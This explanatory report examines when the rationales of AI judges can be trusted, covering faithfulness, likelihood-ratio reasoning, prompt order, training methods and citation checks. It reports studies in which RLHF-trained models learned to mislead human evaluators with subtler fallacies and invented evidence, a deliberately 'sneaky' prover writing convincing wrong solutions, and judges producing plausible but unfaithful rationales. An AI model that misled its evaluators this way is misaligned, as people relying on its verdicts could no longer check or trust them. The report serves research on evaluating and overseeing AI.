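# Step-by-step rationales as a way to judge whether an AI quality assessment can be trusted

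## What an AI quality assessment is and what its rationale can show

An AI quality assessment is a grade, ranking or pass/fail decision that a large language model (LLM) gives to a piece of work against stated criteria. The work may be an essay, a research report, a dataset, a computer program or another model's answer. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and a model in this role is an AI judge. Its output usually consists of a verdict, which is the grade, ranking or decision, and a rationale, which is everything the model shows in support of the verdict: stated reasoning, quotations from the source text, data points, and sometimes code with its result.

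Few people who use AI quality assessments have time to regrade every piece of work, so many read the rationale to decide whether to accept the verdict. Some tools are designed to support this. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) describes EvaluLLM, an IBM prototype that shows a rationale beside each verdict to help users decide whether to trust the results or adjust the settings and run the evaluation again.

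### What goes in and what comes out

An AI judge works from a prompt that contains the work, the criteria, and sometimes source material, such as the document that a summary condenses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one piece of work an absolute score, such as an integer from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two pieces. In reference-guided scoring, the prompt includes a reference answer, which helps with factual tasks where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable.

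Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, write the output of a pairwise judge as J = (r, v), where r is the rationale and v is the verdict, +1 for answer A and −1 for answer B. Developers often train and test judges with a score that depends only on v. Such a score does not constrain r, so two judges can pick the right answer equally often and give quite different reasons.

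AI judges already assess quality in several fields. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, a judge receives an exam task, a reference solution and an answer. It scores the answer on several dimensions worth 100 points in total, and 50 points is a pass. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines models that give a yes/no verdict on whether a program meets its written requirements. *ROBoto2* (2025) presents a tool for assessing clinical trials. A language model answers questions about the trial, a user validates the answers, and a fixed flowchart turns them into a rating.

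### An invented example: rating a clinical trial

The ratings in *ROBoto2* follow RoB 2, a tool from the medical research network Cochrane for judging how far a randomised trial's result may be biased. RoB 2 covers five domains. One is missing outcome data, which can bias the comparison between the trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments) when participants leave before researchers have measured their outcomes. Assessors answer three to seven signalling questions in each domain and arrive at "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". A rating can come without a rationale. For example, a prompt from *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), a benchmark for such assessments, makes the field for the model's reasoning optional.

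This report uses a fictional case as a running example. In a trial with 100 participants in each arm, 18 people left the treatment arm and 6 left the control arm. An AI judge processes the trial report and outputs the verdict "low risk of bias from missing data". The stated reason in its rationale is that dropout was "small and balanced". The rationale also includes a data point (24 of 200 participants), a short piece of code that returns 12%, and a quotation from the report, "few participants withdrew".

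A reader may want to learn from this rationale whether "low risk" is the right rating, whether the argument for it is sound, and whether that argument produced the rating.

### Is the verdict right?

Checking whether a verdict is right requires something to compare it with, normally the judgment of qualified people. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) made this comparison for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, had the exam papers, the evaluation criteria and the correct legal analysis. It still gave uniformly higher scores than the examining committee and largely missed the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had pointed out. Its feedback dealt mostly with surface features, and a reader who had only that feedback would have had little reason to doubt the grades.

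The human reference also has limits, because where qualified people disagree, calling an AI assessment right can only mean that it agrees with that particular reference. In *BenGER*, several human graders marked a subset of the answers to check the judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, a multilingual benchmark of AI judges (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), one annotator labelled each pair of answers and a second person reviewed the label, so the study could not measure how often annotators would have disagreed.

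### Is the argument sound?

An argument can be bad in several ways, and Sun and colleagues give each its own score:

- **Soundness** is high when the cited evidence supports each claim and each inference follows from its premises. A claim that rests on an unsupported premise gets no better score than the premise.
- **Coverage** is high when the rationale deals with the issues that matter for the comparison. A separate model lists these issues without access to the rationale.
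- **Decision support** is high when the claims that survive checking are enough for the verdict, even on the least favourable assumption about any criterion that they leave open.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these values, so a low value reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.46 and an ordinary average of 0.70. Models do much of the checking, so their mistakes can affect the score.

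An AI can reach the right verdict through a poor argument. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of advertisements for a product named "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred set B. They noted that set A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B lacked the phrase "play in advance". OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The rationale from o3 contained three of the experts' four points, while the one from o3-mini contained none. It listed B's "Under 100 Characters" heading, emoji and clear labels as strengths, but o3-mini never checked the length of the advertisements. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Low overlap with the experts' reasons doesn't necessarily mean a bad argument, because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a rationale can give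 valid grounds that the experts left out.

An AI quality assessment can be correct even if its rationale is flawed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) discusses recommendations that are "right for the wrong reason". A reader who spots the bad reason may reject a correct answer, and one who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

### Did the argument produce the verdict?

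This is a question about cause and effect inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for answering "yes" about a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer. First, the steps must affect the answer. A step fails this condition if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Second, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning rather than on some unstated factor. Third, the text must state every factor that was critical to the result, though it need not describe every internal computation. In the trial example, one thing to check is whether the judge would still have output "low risk" if the sentence about withdrawals had been missing from the report.

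Reading a rationale closely cannot show whether it faithfully describes how the model reached its assessment. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem.

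### Plausible, faithful and verifiable

Plausibility, faithfulness and verifiability are different properties, and treating them as one causes much confusion about rationales. A rationale is plausible if it convinces its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that a rationale can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation matches how the model works. A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies what it explains. An individual claim in a rationale is verifiable if the reader can check it without trusting the model, even if the claim turns out to be false.

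Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur alone. For example, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might have a separate component trained to write explanations like those people write. These explanations may persuade a court, but nothing ties them to the prediction, and nobody can yet check whether the defendant will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss both this kind of component and the courtroom setting, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in court.

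A large linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a printout of all its weights is an accurate account of how it reached its output. Fok and Weld use this example to show that a faithful explanation can be useless for checking a decision. A page of several thousand weights is also unlikely to convince anybody.

A reader can sometimes confirm that a step in a rationale is wrong without learning how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the longest side of a right triangle as 16 when the correct length is 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. If the shorter sides are 5 and 12, any reader can see that 16 is wrong, because 25 + 144 = 169, which is 13 squared. The 16 also cannot have led to the final answer, since the model went on to use 13.

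A rationale is often plausible and useful for checking an answer without being a faithful account of how the model reached it. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, as a schoolchild would. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had also used something closer to a lookup table, which its description left out. A reader can still use the description to check the sum.

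Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a person who must accept or reject a single verdict. In their example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path. If the reader traces the path and it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the claim is true, however the AI found the path. But a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit.

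Their argument covers only the single decision. Someone who plans to run the same judge on a thousand more trial reports needs to know what drives its ratings, including whether something other than the work, such as an author label, can change them. An unfaithful rationale misleads them about this even when the verdict is right. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call AI judges' systematic production of plausible but unfaithful rationales "rationalization bias".

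### How much a passed check should raise trust

Suppose that a reader has checked something in the rationale and found it in order. How much more should the reader now trust the verdict? The answer depends on how often wrong verdicts pass the same check. Probability theory gives the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the verdict is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Prior odds are the odds before the check, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the share of right verdicts that pass the check divided by the share of wrong verdicts that pass it.

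An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose 80% of a judge's verdicts are right, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. The reader checks only whether the rationale sounds convincing, and 95% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the posterior odds are 4.75 to 1. Passing the check raises the probability that a verdict is right from 80% to about 83%. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 760 of the 800 right ones and 160 of the 200 wrong ones pass, so a reader who accepts all 920 accepts 160 mistakes.

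If a stronger check lets only 20% of wrong verdicts pass, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 and the posterior odds are 19 to 1. The chance that a passing verdict is right rises to 95%, and accepted mistakes fall from 160 to 40. A verdict that fails the weaker check has a 50% chance of being right, compared with 20% for one that fails the stronger check.

One measurement of the pass rate for wrong verdicts is higher than the 80% figure. Mikhailov and colleagues gave annotators rationales from AI judges, without the instruction or the answers being compared, and asked which answer each rationale favoured. Where the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the annotators inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. So if the check is whether the rationale supports its verdict, most wrong verdicts pass. Even if every right verdict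 also passed, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.87, about 1.15, and a reader who was 80% confident in a verdict before the check would be about 82% confident after it. The sample was small, with 390 rationales in three languages, and some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible, but the figure would have to be much lower than 87% for a good fit between rationale and verdict to be strong evidence.

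The formula does not include faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, yet a user who noticed the pattern could perfectly separate correct outputs from wrong ones. For this reason, they also warn against taking better user performance as proof that an explanation is faithful.

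The rule has two limits. First, the result depends as much on the starting point as on the check. If the judge is right only half the time, the strong check from the example raises trust to 83%, no higher than the weak check did from a start of 80%. Second, a reader may multiply the ratios of two checks only if passing the first doesn't make passing the second more likely, both among right verdicts and among wrong ones. Reading the same persuasive paragraph twice therefore counts as only one check. For the fictional trial, it is most useful to know how often the quotation, the count and the code would each appear, in good order, alongside a "low risk" rating that was wrong.

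## How models are made to write rationales

How often an AI judge gives a sound-looking rationale for a wrong verdict depends partly on how it was prompted and trained. The prompt determines whether the rationale comes before or after the verdict. In training, developers can reward the model for reaching the right verdict, for winning readers' approval or for writing text that is easy to check.

### Verdict first or reasoning first

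A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token can depend on the prompt and on the tokens before it, but not on tokens that come later. The order of the output therefore limits which part can influence the other. Let x be the prompt, and let r and v again stand for the rationale and the verdict. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the probability of a complete output is

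P(v | x) × P(r | x, v)

and if it asks for the reasoning first, the probability is

P(r | x) × P(v | x, r).

In the verdict-first formula, the probability of the verdict does not depend on r. Suppose the judge of the fictional trial outputs "low risk" and then writes that dropout was "small and balanced". Deleting that sentence would not have changed the rating, because the rating came first. The sentence is a post-hoc explanation. It may still be a good argument, and it may happen to name the factors that led to the rating. But the model wrote it after "low risk", and the text most likely to follow a verdict is text that supports it, whether or not the verdict is right.

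In the reasoning-first formula, the verdict can depend on r, though a model may give the same verdict whatever reasoning it has written. Models usually sample text with some randomness, so two runs can produce different reasoning and, as a result, different verdicts. In seven of ten runs on the trial report, for example, the judge might calculate the overall dropout rate and conclude "low risk". In the other three, it might cite the 18 people who left one arm and the 6 who left the other, and conclude "some concerns". A reader who sees only one run gets a fluent argument and can't tell that other runs reached a different verdict.

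Many current models generate a reasoning trace before the output that users see. A judge of this kind can reason before reaching a verdict even if its visible output begins with the verdict. The explanation printed after the verdict is still post-hoc and may not match the trace.

Some prompts ask for a note and a score on each criterion before the overall verdict. For the trial, the judge would answer the signalling questions about missing data one at a time and then rate the domain. If the model writes the rating itself, its answers may or may not influence it. But if a fixed rule computes the rating, as the flowchart in *ROBoto2* does, the answers determine it, and a reader who disputes the rating can trace it to a particular answer. This doesn't settle how the model arrived at that answer, because the note on each criterion can come before or after the score. Some protocols also lock the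 quoted evidence before scoring starts.

To improve a verdict, reasoning has to raise the considerations that qualified graders would weigh, but datasets of human grades often record only the grade. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a model to reconstruct the missing reasoning through rejection sampling, which means generating many candidates and keeping only those that pass a test. They used the reconstructed reasoning to fine-tune open models as judges and to write clearer grading guidelines for proprietary models. Agreement with human graders improved significantly across several datasets, and with the clearer guidelines different models also agreed more with each other. The result for guidelines suggests that some of the benefit comes from better-defined criteria, which a judge can use in any order. The reconstructed reasoning is a guess about what the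 graders were thinking, made when the grade was already known.

### Judges trained to reason before they score

Developers can also train a judge to reason before it gives a verdict. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for this purpose, the judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and a program compares the verdict with a human label. The reward R is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then shifts the model's parameters in the direction

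R × ∇[log P(r | x) + log P(v | x, r)],

where ∇ stands for the change in parameters that would make the text in brackets more likely. The same R multiplies both terms. When the verdict matches, training makes every sentence of the reasoning more likely, including any false ones.

Suppose the human label for the trial is "high risk". One rationale cites the fact that three times as many people left the treatment arm as the control arm. Another includes the false claim that the trial report gives no dropout figures. Both end in "high risk", so both receive a reward of 1. A third rationale has all the numbers right but ends in "some concerns", so it receives 0. Over many examples, accurate reasoning should lead to matching verdicts more often, so training indirectly favours it. This effect is weak when there are few possible verdicts, because a judge that picks between two answers at random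 receives the reward half the time, whatever it writes beforehand.

The reward also doesn't require the judge to mention everything it used. If human graders in the training data tended to favour trials from famous hospitals, a judge could get a higher reward by doing the same, with no penalty for writing only about dropout.

Rewarding right answers does not keep reasoning readable either. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only the correctness of the final answer. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's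 *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility*, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to be able to check the reasoning. The model was solving problems rather than grading work, but a grading model rewarded only for its verdicts is trained in the same way.

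### Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

A user of an AI judge may see the raw reasoning trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that the model wrote separately. Any of the three can appear in the same place on the screen under the same heading.

For the same fictional trial, a raw trace might show the model comparing 18 with 6, considering whether that counts as balanced, calculating that 12% of participants left, and concluding "low risk". A summary might read "overall dropout was 12%, which is low", and a post-hoc explanation might read "dropout was small and balanced".

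Of these texts, only the raw trace existed before the verdict, so only it could have influenced the verdict. It is also the longest and often the hardest to read. The summary draws on the trace but leaves out the moment of doubt, which a reviewer would most like to see. Without the trace, the reader cannot tell that anything is missing. A model can write the post-hoc explanation without a trace, using only the work and the verdict, even if a different system produced the verdict.

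*Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one model writes rationales for another model's answers. QAGNN answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 then received the question, QAGNN's answer, relevant facts from a database and a few expert-written examples, and wrote a rationale that supported the answer and argued against the other options. GPT-3.5 had no part in choosing the answer, so its rationale could not be an account of how QAGNN chose it.

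For each of 250 questions, three crowd workers compared GPT-3.5's rationale with one written by other crowd workers. They preferred the model's version 67.2% of the time and the human one 37.8% of the time. These published shares add up to more than 100%, so they are best read as approximate. The workers found the model's text more informative but also more repetitive, and found its case against the other options more convincing. They often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was only 0.13.

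The comparison included only questions that QAGNN had answered correctly, and workers were told to treat its answer as correct even if they disagreed. The result therefore shows which explanations of right answers people prefer, but not whether the preferred style would have helped them notice a wrong answer. When Mishra and colleagues also showed rationales for wrong answers to staff at an industrial research lab, trust in the rationales fell. A possible remedy is to review the answer before explaining it. Even simple versions of this step caught up to 71% of QAGNN's wrong answers.

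### Which qualities win approval

Developers also use preferences like these to train models. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied which qualities of a rationale are associated with human approval. They used the questions that called for reasoning from two public collections in which people had compared pairs of model responses. Of these questions, 1,367 came from Chatbot Arena, mostly on mathematics and logic, and 80 came from MT-Bench. Three language models scored the responses on 12 attributes, and three of the researchers scored a sample by hand. Li and colleagues then used a statistical model to predict the human preferences from the scores, and measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

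Correctness, plausibility and completeness were the strongest predictors overall. Four sets of scores for each of two collections give eight lists of the five most influential attributes. Correctness appears in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Li and colleagues define plausibility as seeming believable "regardless of truth", so this evidence suggests that people reward a rationale for being correct and, separately, for seeming believable.

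Faithfulness appears in only one of the eight lists, which is unsurprising because neither the people who compared the responses nor the scorers could see the computation behind them. The scorers' definition of faithfulness also included support from the evidence provided, which they could inspect. The results concern reasoning problems with definite answers, where correctness is easier to see. For essays or research reports, readers may have to rely more on plausibility.

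### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such preferences to train a model. People rate the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the first model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of convincing mistakes, the reward model will tend to score those mistakes highly, and training can make the first model's mistakes more convincing.

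*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, so its output had the same form as a pairwise AI judge's. Wen and colleagues trained one model on this task with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the study's participants checked code.

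They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without revealing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per output and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions or problems.

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and 14.3 on the programs. People also became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones:

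| Task and reward | Human judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.44 → 1.54 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.14 → 1.42 |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.38 → 2.09 |

The ratios in the last column use human approval as the check. They are based on the assumption that people approved every right output, so the real ratios would be lower. In the top row, approval could have raised confidence from 80% to at most 91% before the training and at most 86% after it.

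Participants tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But training had made the errors harder to find. The model no longer sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through an argument, its fallacies were subtler, and readers found its invented evidence more convincing. The code was also harder to follow, and some wrong programs passed every test that participants wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

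Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce part of this work and raised serious doubts about the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were never given the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and could not be rewarded for being right, so persuasion was the main way to improve its score.

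Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model with room for it, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose, which it had done in the original set-up. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. In the programming task they found a milder version of the flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

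*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of this critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who lack the time to check a long document. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strongly this incentive affects ordinary training.

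The human measurements still hold despite the critique, since people did approve more of these models' mistakes. But the critique changes what they show, because the effect appeared in models whose rewards came from a source with access to the argument but not the passage. A person who rates an AI judge's rationale without opening the trial report also has the argument without the evidence. Such ratings would be a poor basis for training a judge, even if RLHF works well when raters can see the evidence.

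Other experiments had similar results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). In *RLHS* (2025), people shopped with the help of AI models. Their satisfaction with a model trained by RLHF was slightly higher at first, then dropped significantly once they learned how their purchases had turned out. The paper proposes collecting ratings after a simulation has revealed the outcome instead. For an AI judge, this would mean asking people to rate a rationale only after they know whether the verdict was right.

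### Training for checkability

Another approach rewards a model for text that a weaker checker can assess correctly. Kirchner and colleagues did this with a "prover", which writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a much smaller "verifier", which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. They divided the training problems into two halves so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one. Each round of training then had these steps:

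1. **Train the verifier.** Starting from its original state, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. In the first round the solutions come from the prover before any of this training. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. **Train the prover.** The prover also starts from its original state. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
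3. **Update the examples.** The new prover's solutions, helpful and sneaky, go into the mixture for the next verifier. Nothing else carries over from one round to the next.

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. Let d be a solution's verifier score minus the average for its batch. The reward is:

- d, if d is above 0 and the solution is correct or incorrect as the role demands
- −d, if d is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role
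- −1, if d is 0 or less

A helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late example, it divides 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The solution therefore calls for four gallons rather than three, and the later steps follow correctly from that error.

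Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors to test whether text that a small model can check is also easier for people to check. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds for each, without a calculator. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and more of them were correct. Checkability training thus avoided the loss of readability that came from rewarding correctness alone. There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. It comes from a pilot in which 10 contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

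The prover trained to write solutions that are easy to check got about 60% of the problems right, while the one trained only on correctness got about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge.

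Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, ran a version of this method on smaller, openly available models and found a larger tax. Their prover solved 22.3% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for a model trained only on correctness. They then separated the two jobs, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A "solver" trained for correctness works out the answer, and a "translator" rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator is rewarded for a convincing version of a right answer and penalized for one of a wrong answer. Translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

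The translator is called "faithful" because its answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of test cases. Matching the answer is a much weaker property than naming the factors that produced it. The translator can replace the solver's reasoning with different reasoning that is easier to follow, so its text may be a poor guide to how the solver works.

Applying this method to AI judges would require verdicts known to be right, which are scarce in fields where qualified graders disagree. A solution to a school mathematics problem also contains nearly everything needed to check it, whereas a rationale for a "low risk" rating has to be checked against the trial report it refers to. A verifier that never sees the report could only learn which rationales sound right, much like the reward models that never saw the passage.

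## Quoting and pointing to the source text

A reader who sees only the claim that dropout was "small and balanced" has to search the whole trial report to check it. A quotation or a link to a passage shortens that search, but the reader then has to check whether the passage exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the rest of the report contradicts it. A program can reliably confirm that a passage exists. Programs make more mistakes when judging whether it supports the claim, and looking for contradictions is the hardest check to automate.

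### How a passage gets into the rationale

The simplest method is to have the judge copy a passage. The judge generates the quotation like any other text, so nothing forces the words to match the source. The judge may drop a qualifier, merge two sentences or write a plausible sentence that the document doesn't contain. Some software records positions instead of words. As Onweller, Lumer and colleagues note in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, returns references tied to character positions in the source documents. If a program copies the text at those positions, the quotation will match the source even if the judge chose a poor passage.

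A retriever is a search program that selects passages from the document. One common method, BM25, ranks paragraphs by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for paragraph length. For an AI judge, the query might be the verdict and the stated reason. The retriever returns unaltered text, and it ranks a paragraph that contradicts the verdict as highly as one that agrees with it if both share the same words with the query. Because BM25 matches words, a search for "dropout" can miss a paragraph about people who "left the study".

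Copying and retrieval find text that matches the output. Context attribution, the approach taken by tools such as ContextCite, estimates which passages influenced the output. One way to do this is to delete a passage s from the prompt x and measure how much the probability of the verdict v changes:

influence of s = log P(v | x) − log P(v | x without s)

Suppose the judge gives "low risk" with a probability of 0.80 when it has the full trial report. Without the sentence about withdrawals the probability falls to 0.50, and without the sentence about recruitment it falls to 0.78. With natural logarithms, the influence of the two sentences is 0.47 and 0.03. (The numbers are invented.)

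Deleting one passage at a time can mislead. If the report gives the dropout figures in both the abstract and the results, deleting either copy leaves the other, so both seem unimportant. One remedy is to delete many random combinations of passages and fit a linear model that predicts the log-probability from which passages remain. The judge must be run again after each deletion. If it reasons before its verdict, it must also write new reasoning each time, because the old reasoning may repeat the deleted content.

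A passage can influence a rating without being a good reason for it. If deleting the hospital's name lowers the probability of "low risk" more than deleting the dropout figures does, the user has found a fault in the judge rather than evidence for the rating. Context attribution therefore helps readers assess whether a rationale is faithful, while copied and retrieved passages help them verify a claim.

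### Does the passage exist?

A program can search the source for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation marks. In the trial example it finds "few participants withdrew", so the check passes. The check can wrongly fail when software has extracted a PDF's text badly or when the judge has shortened a quotation with an ellipsis.

For web sources, the equivalent check is whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations of sources that don't exist from citations of real sources that don't support the claim. The first kind of error has become uncommon in some settings. Onweller and colleagues had 14 language models write research reports with links, and for 12 of the models more than 94% of the links worked. A link can also fail because the page is behind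 a paywall or no longer exists.

A genuine quotation is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Suppose that 99% of right verdicts and 97% of wrong ones come with genuine quotations. The likelihood ratio is then 1.02, so finding that the quotations are genuine hardly changes the odds. Finding an invented quotation is more informative, because in this hypothetical example invented quotations are three times as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones. A rationale that contains one also loses its main advantage, since the reader must still search the whole document.

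### Does it support the claim?

"Few participants withdrew" supports the claim that dropout was small, but it doesn't show whether dropout was balanced. Whether the quotation passes depends on how the check treats partial support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which deals with training research agents, prompts a model to accept a cited snippet if it supports "some key points" of the statement, so the trial quotation would pass. Onweller and colleagues' check fails a claim if the source contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain, so the same quotation would fail.

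Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, automated the checks for existence and support together. They studied research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another before one of them writes the final report. For each sentence that an agent wrote, their method works as follows:

1. **Find the support.** A language model extracts every passage from the agent's input that supports the sentence. A program confirms that each passage appears there word for word, and the model then tests whether the passages together support the whole sentence. If they don't, the sentence is a hallucination.
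2. **Remove passages without a source.** The model repeats the test using only passages that carry a citation.
3. **Compare the citations.** The model repeats the test using only passages whose citations also appear in the agent's sentence. A failure here means that the evidence exists but the sentence doesn't cite enough of it.

The method agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.62 between the method and the final human labels and 0.71 between the human annotators. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search and research tools by Venkit, Laban and colleagues, compared a model's support judgments with human ones in 100 cases and found a correlation of 0.62. If the model and the humans had each marked half the cases as supported, that correlation would mean they agreed on 81% of them. A reviewer can use checks of this quality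 to decide where to look first, but they make too many errors to replace the reviewer where a single verdict matters.

### How often citations pass

Several audits have used automated tools to check whether sources support the claims in AI-written answers and research reports. An AI judge that cites sources for its claims has a similar task to the systems tested, although those systems were not grading work.

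Venkit and colleagues built two tables for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the source supports the statement. In their example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. They also calculated thoroughness, the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. The example has ten such pairs, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A judge could score well on accuracy by citing a few safe passages and leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

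| Audit | What counts as a pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | The cited page supports the statement | 31–79%, depending on the tool |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | The cited page supports the facts in the sentence | 39–77% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 2026 | A sentence that needs a citation has one that supports it | 7%, 29% and 59% for three open-source systems |

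In the August 2025 audit, GPT-5 had both the highest figure, 79% in its deep research mode, and the lowest, 31% with ordinary web search. The low of 7% in the bottom row came from a system that ran on a small model and often cited sources for precise statistics it had invented.

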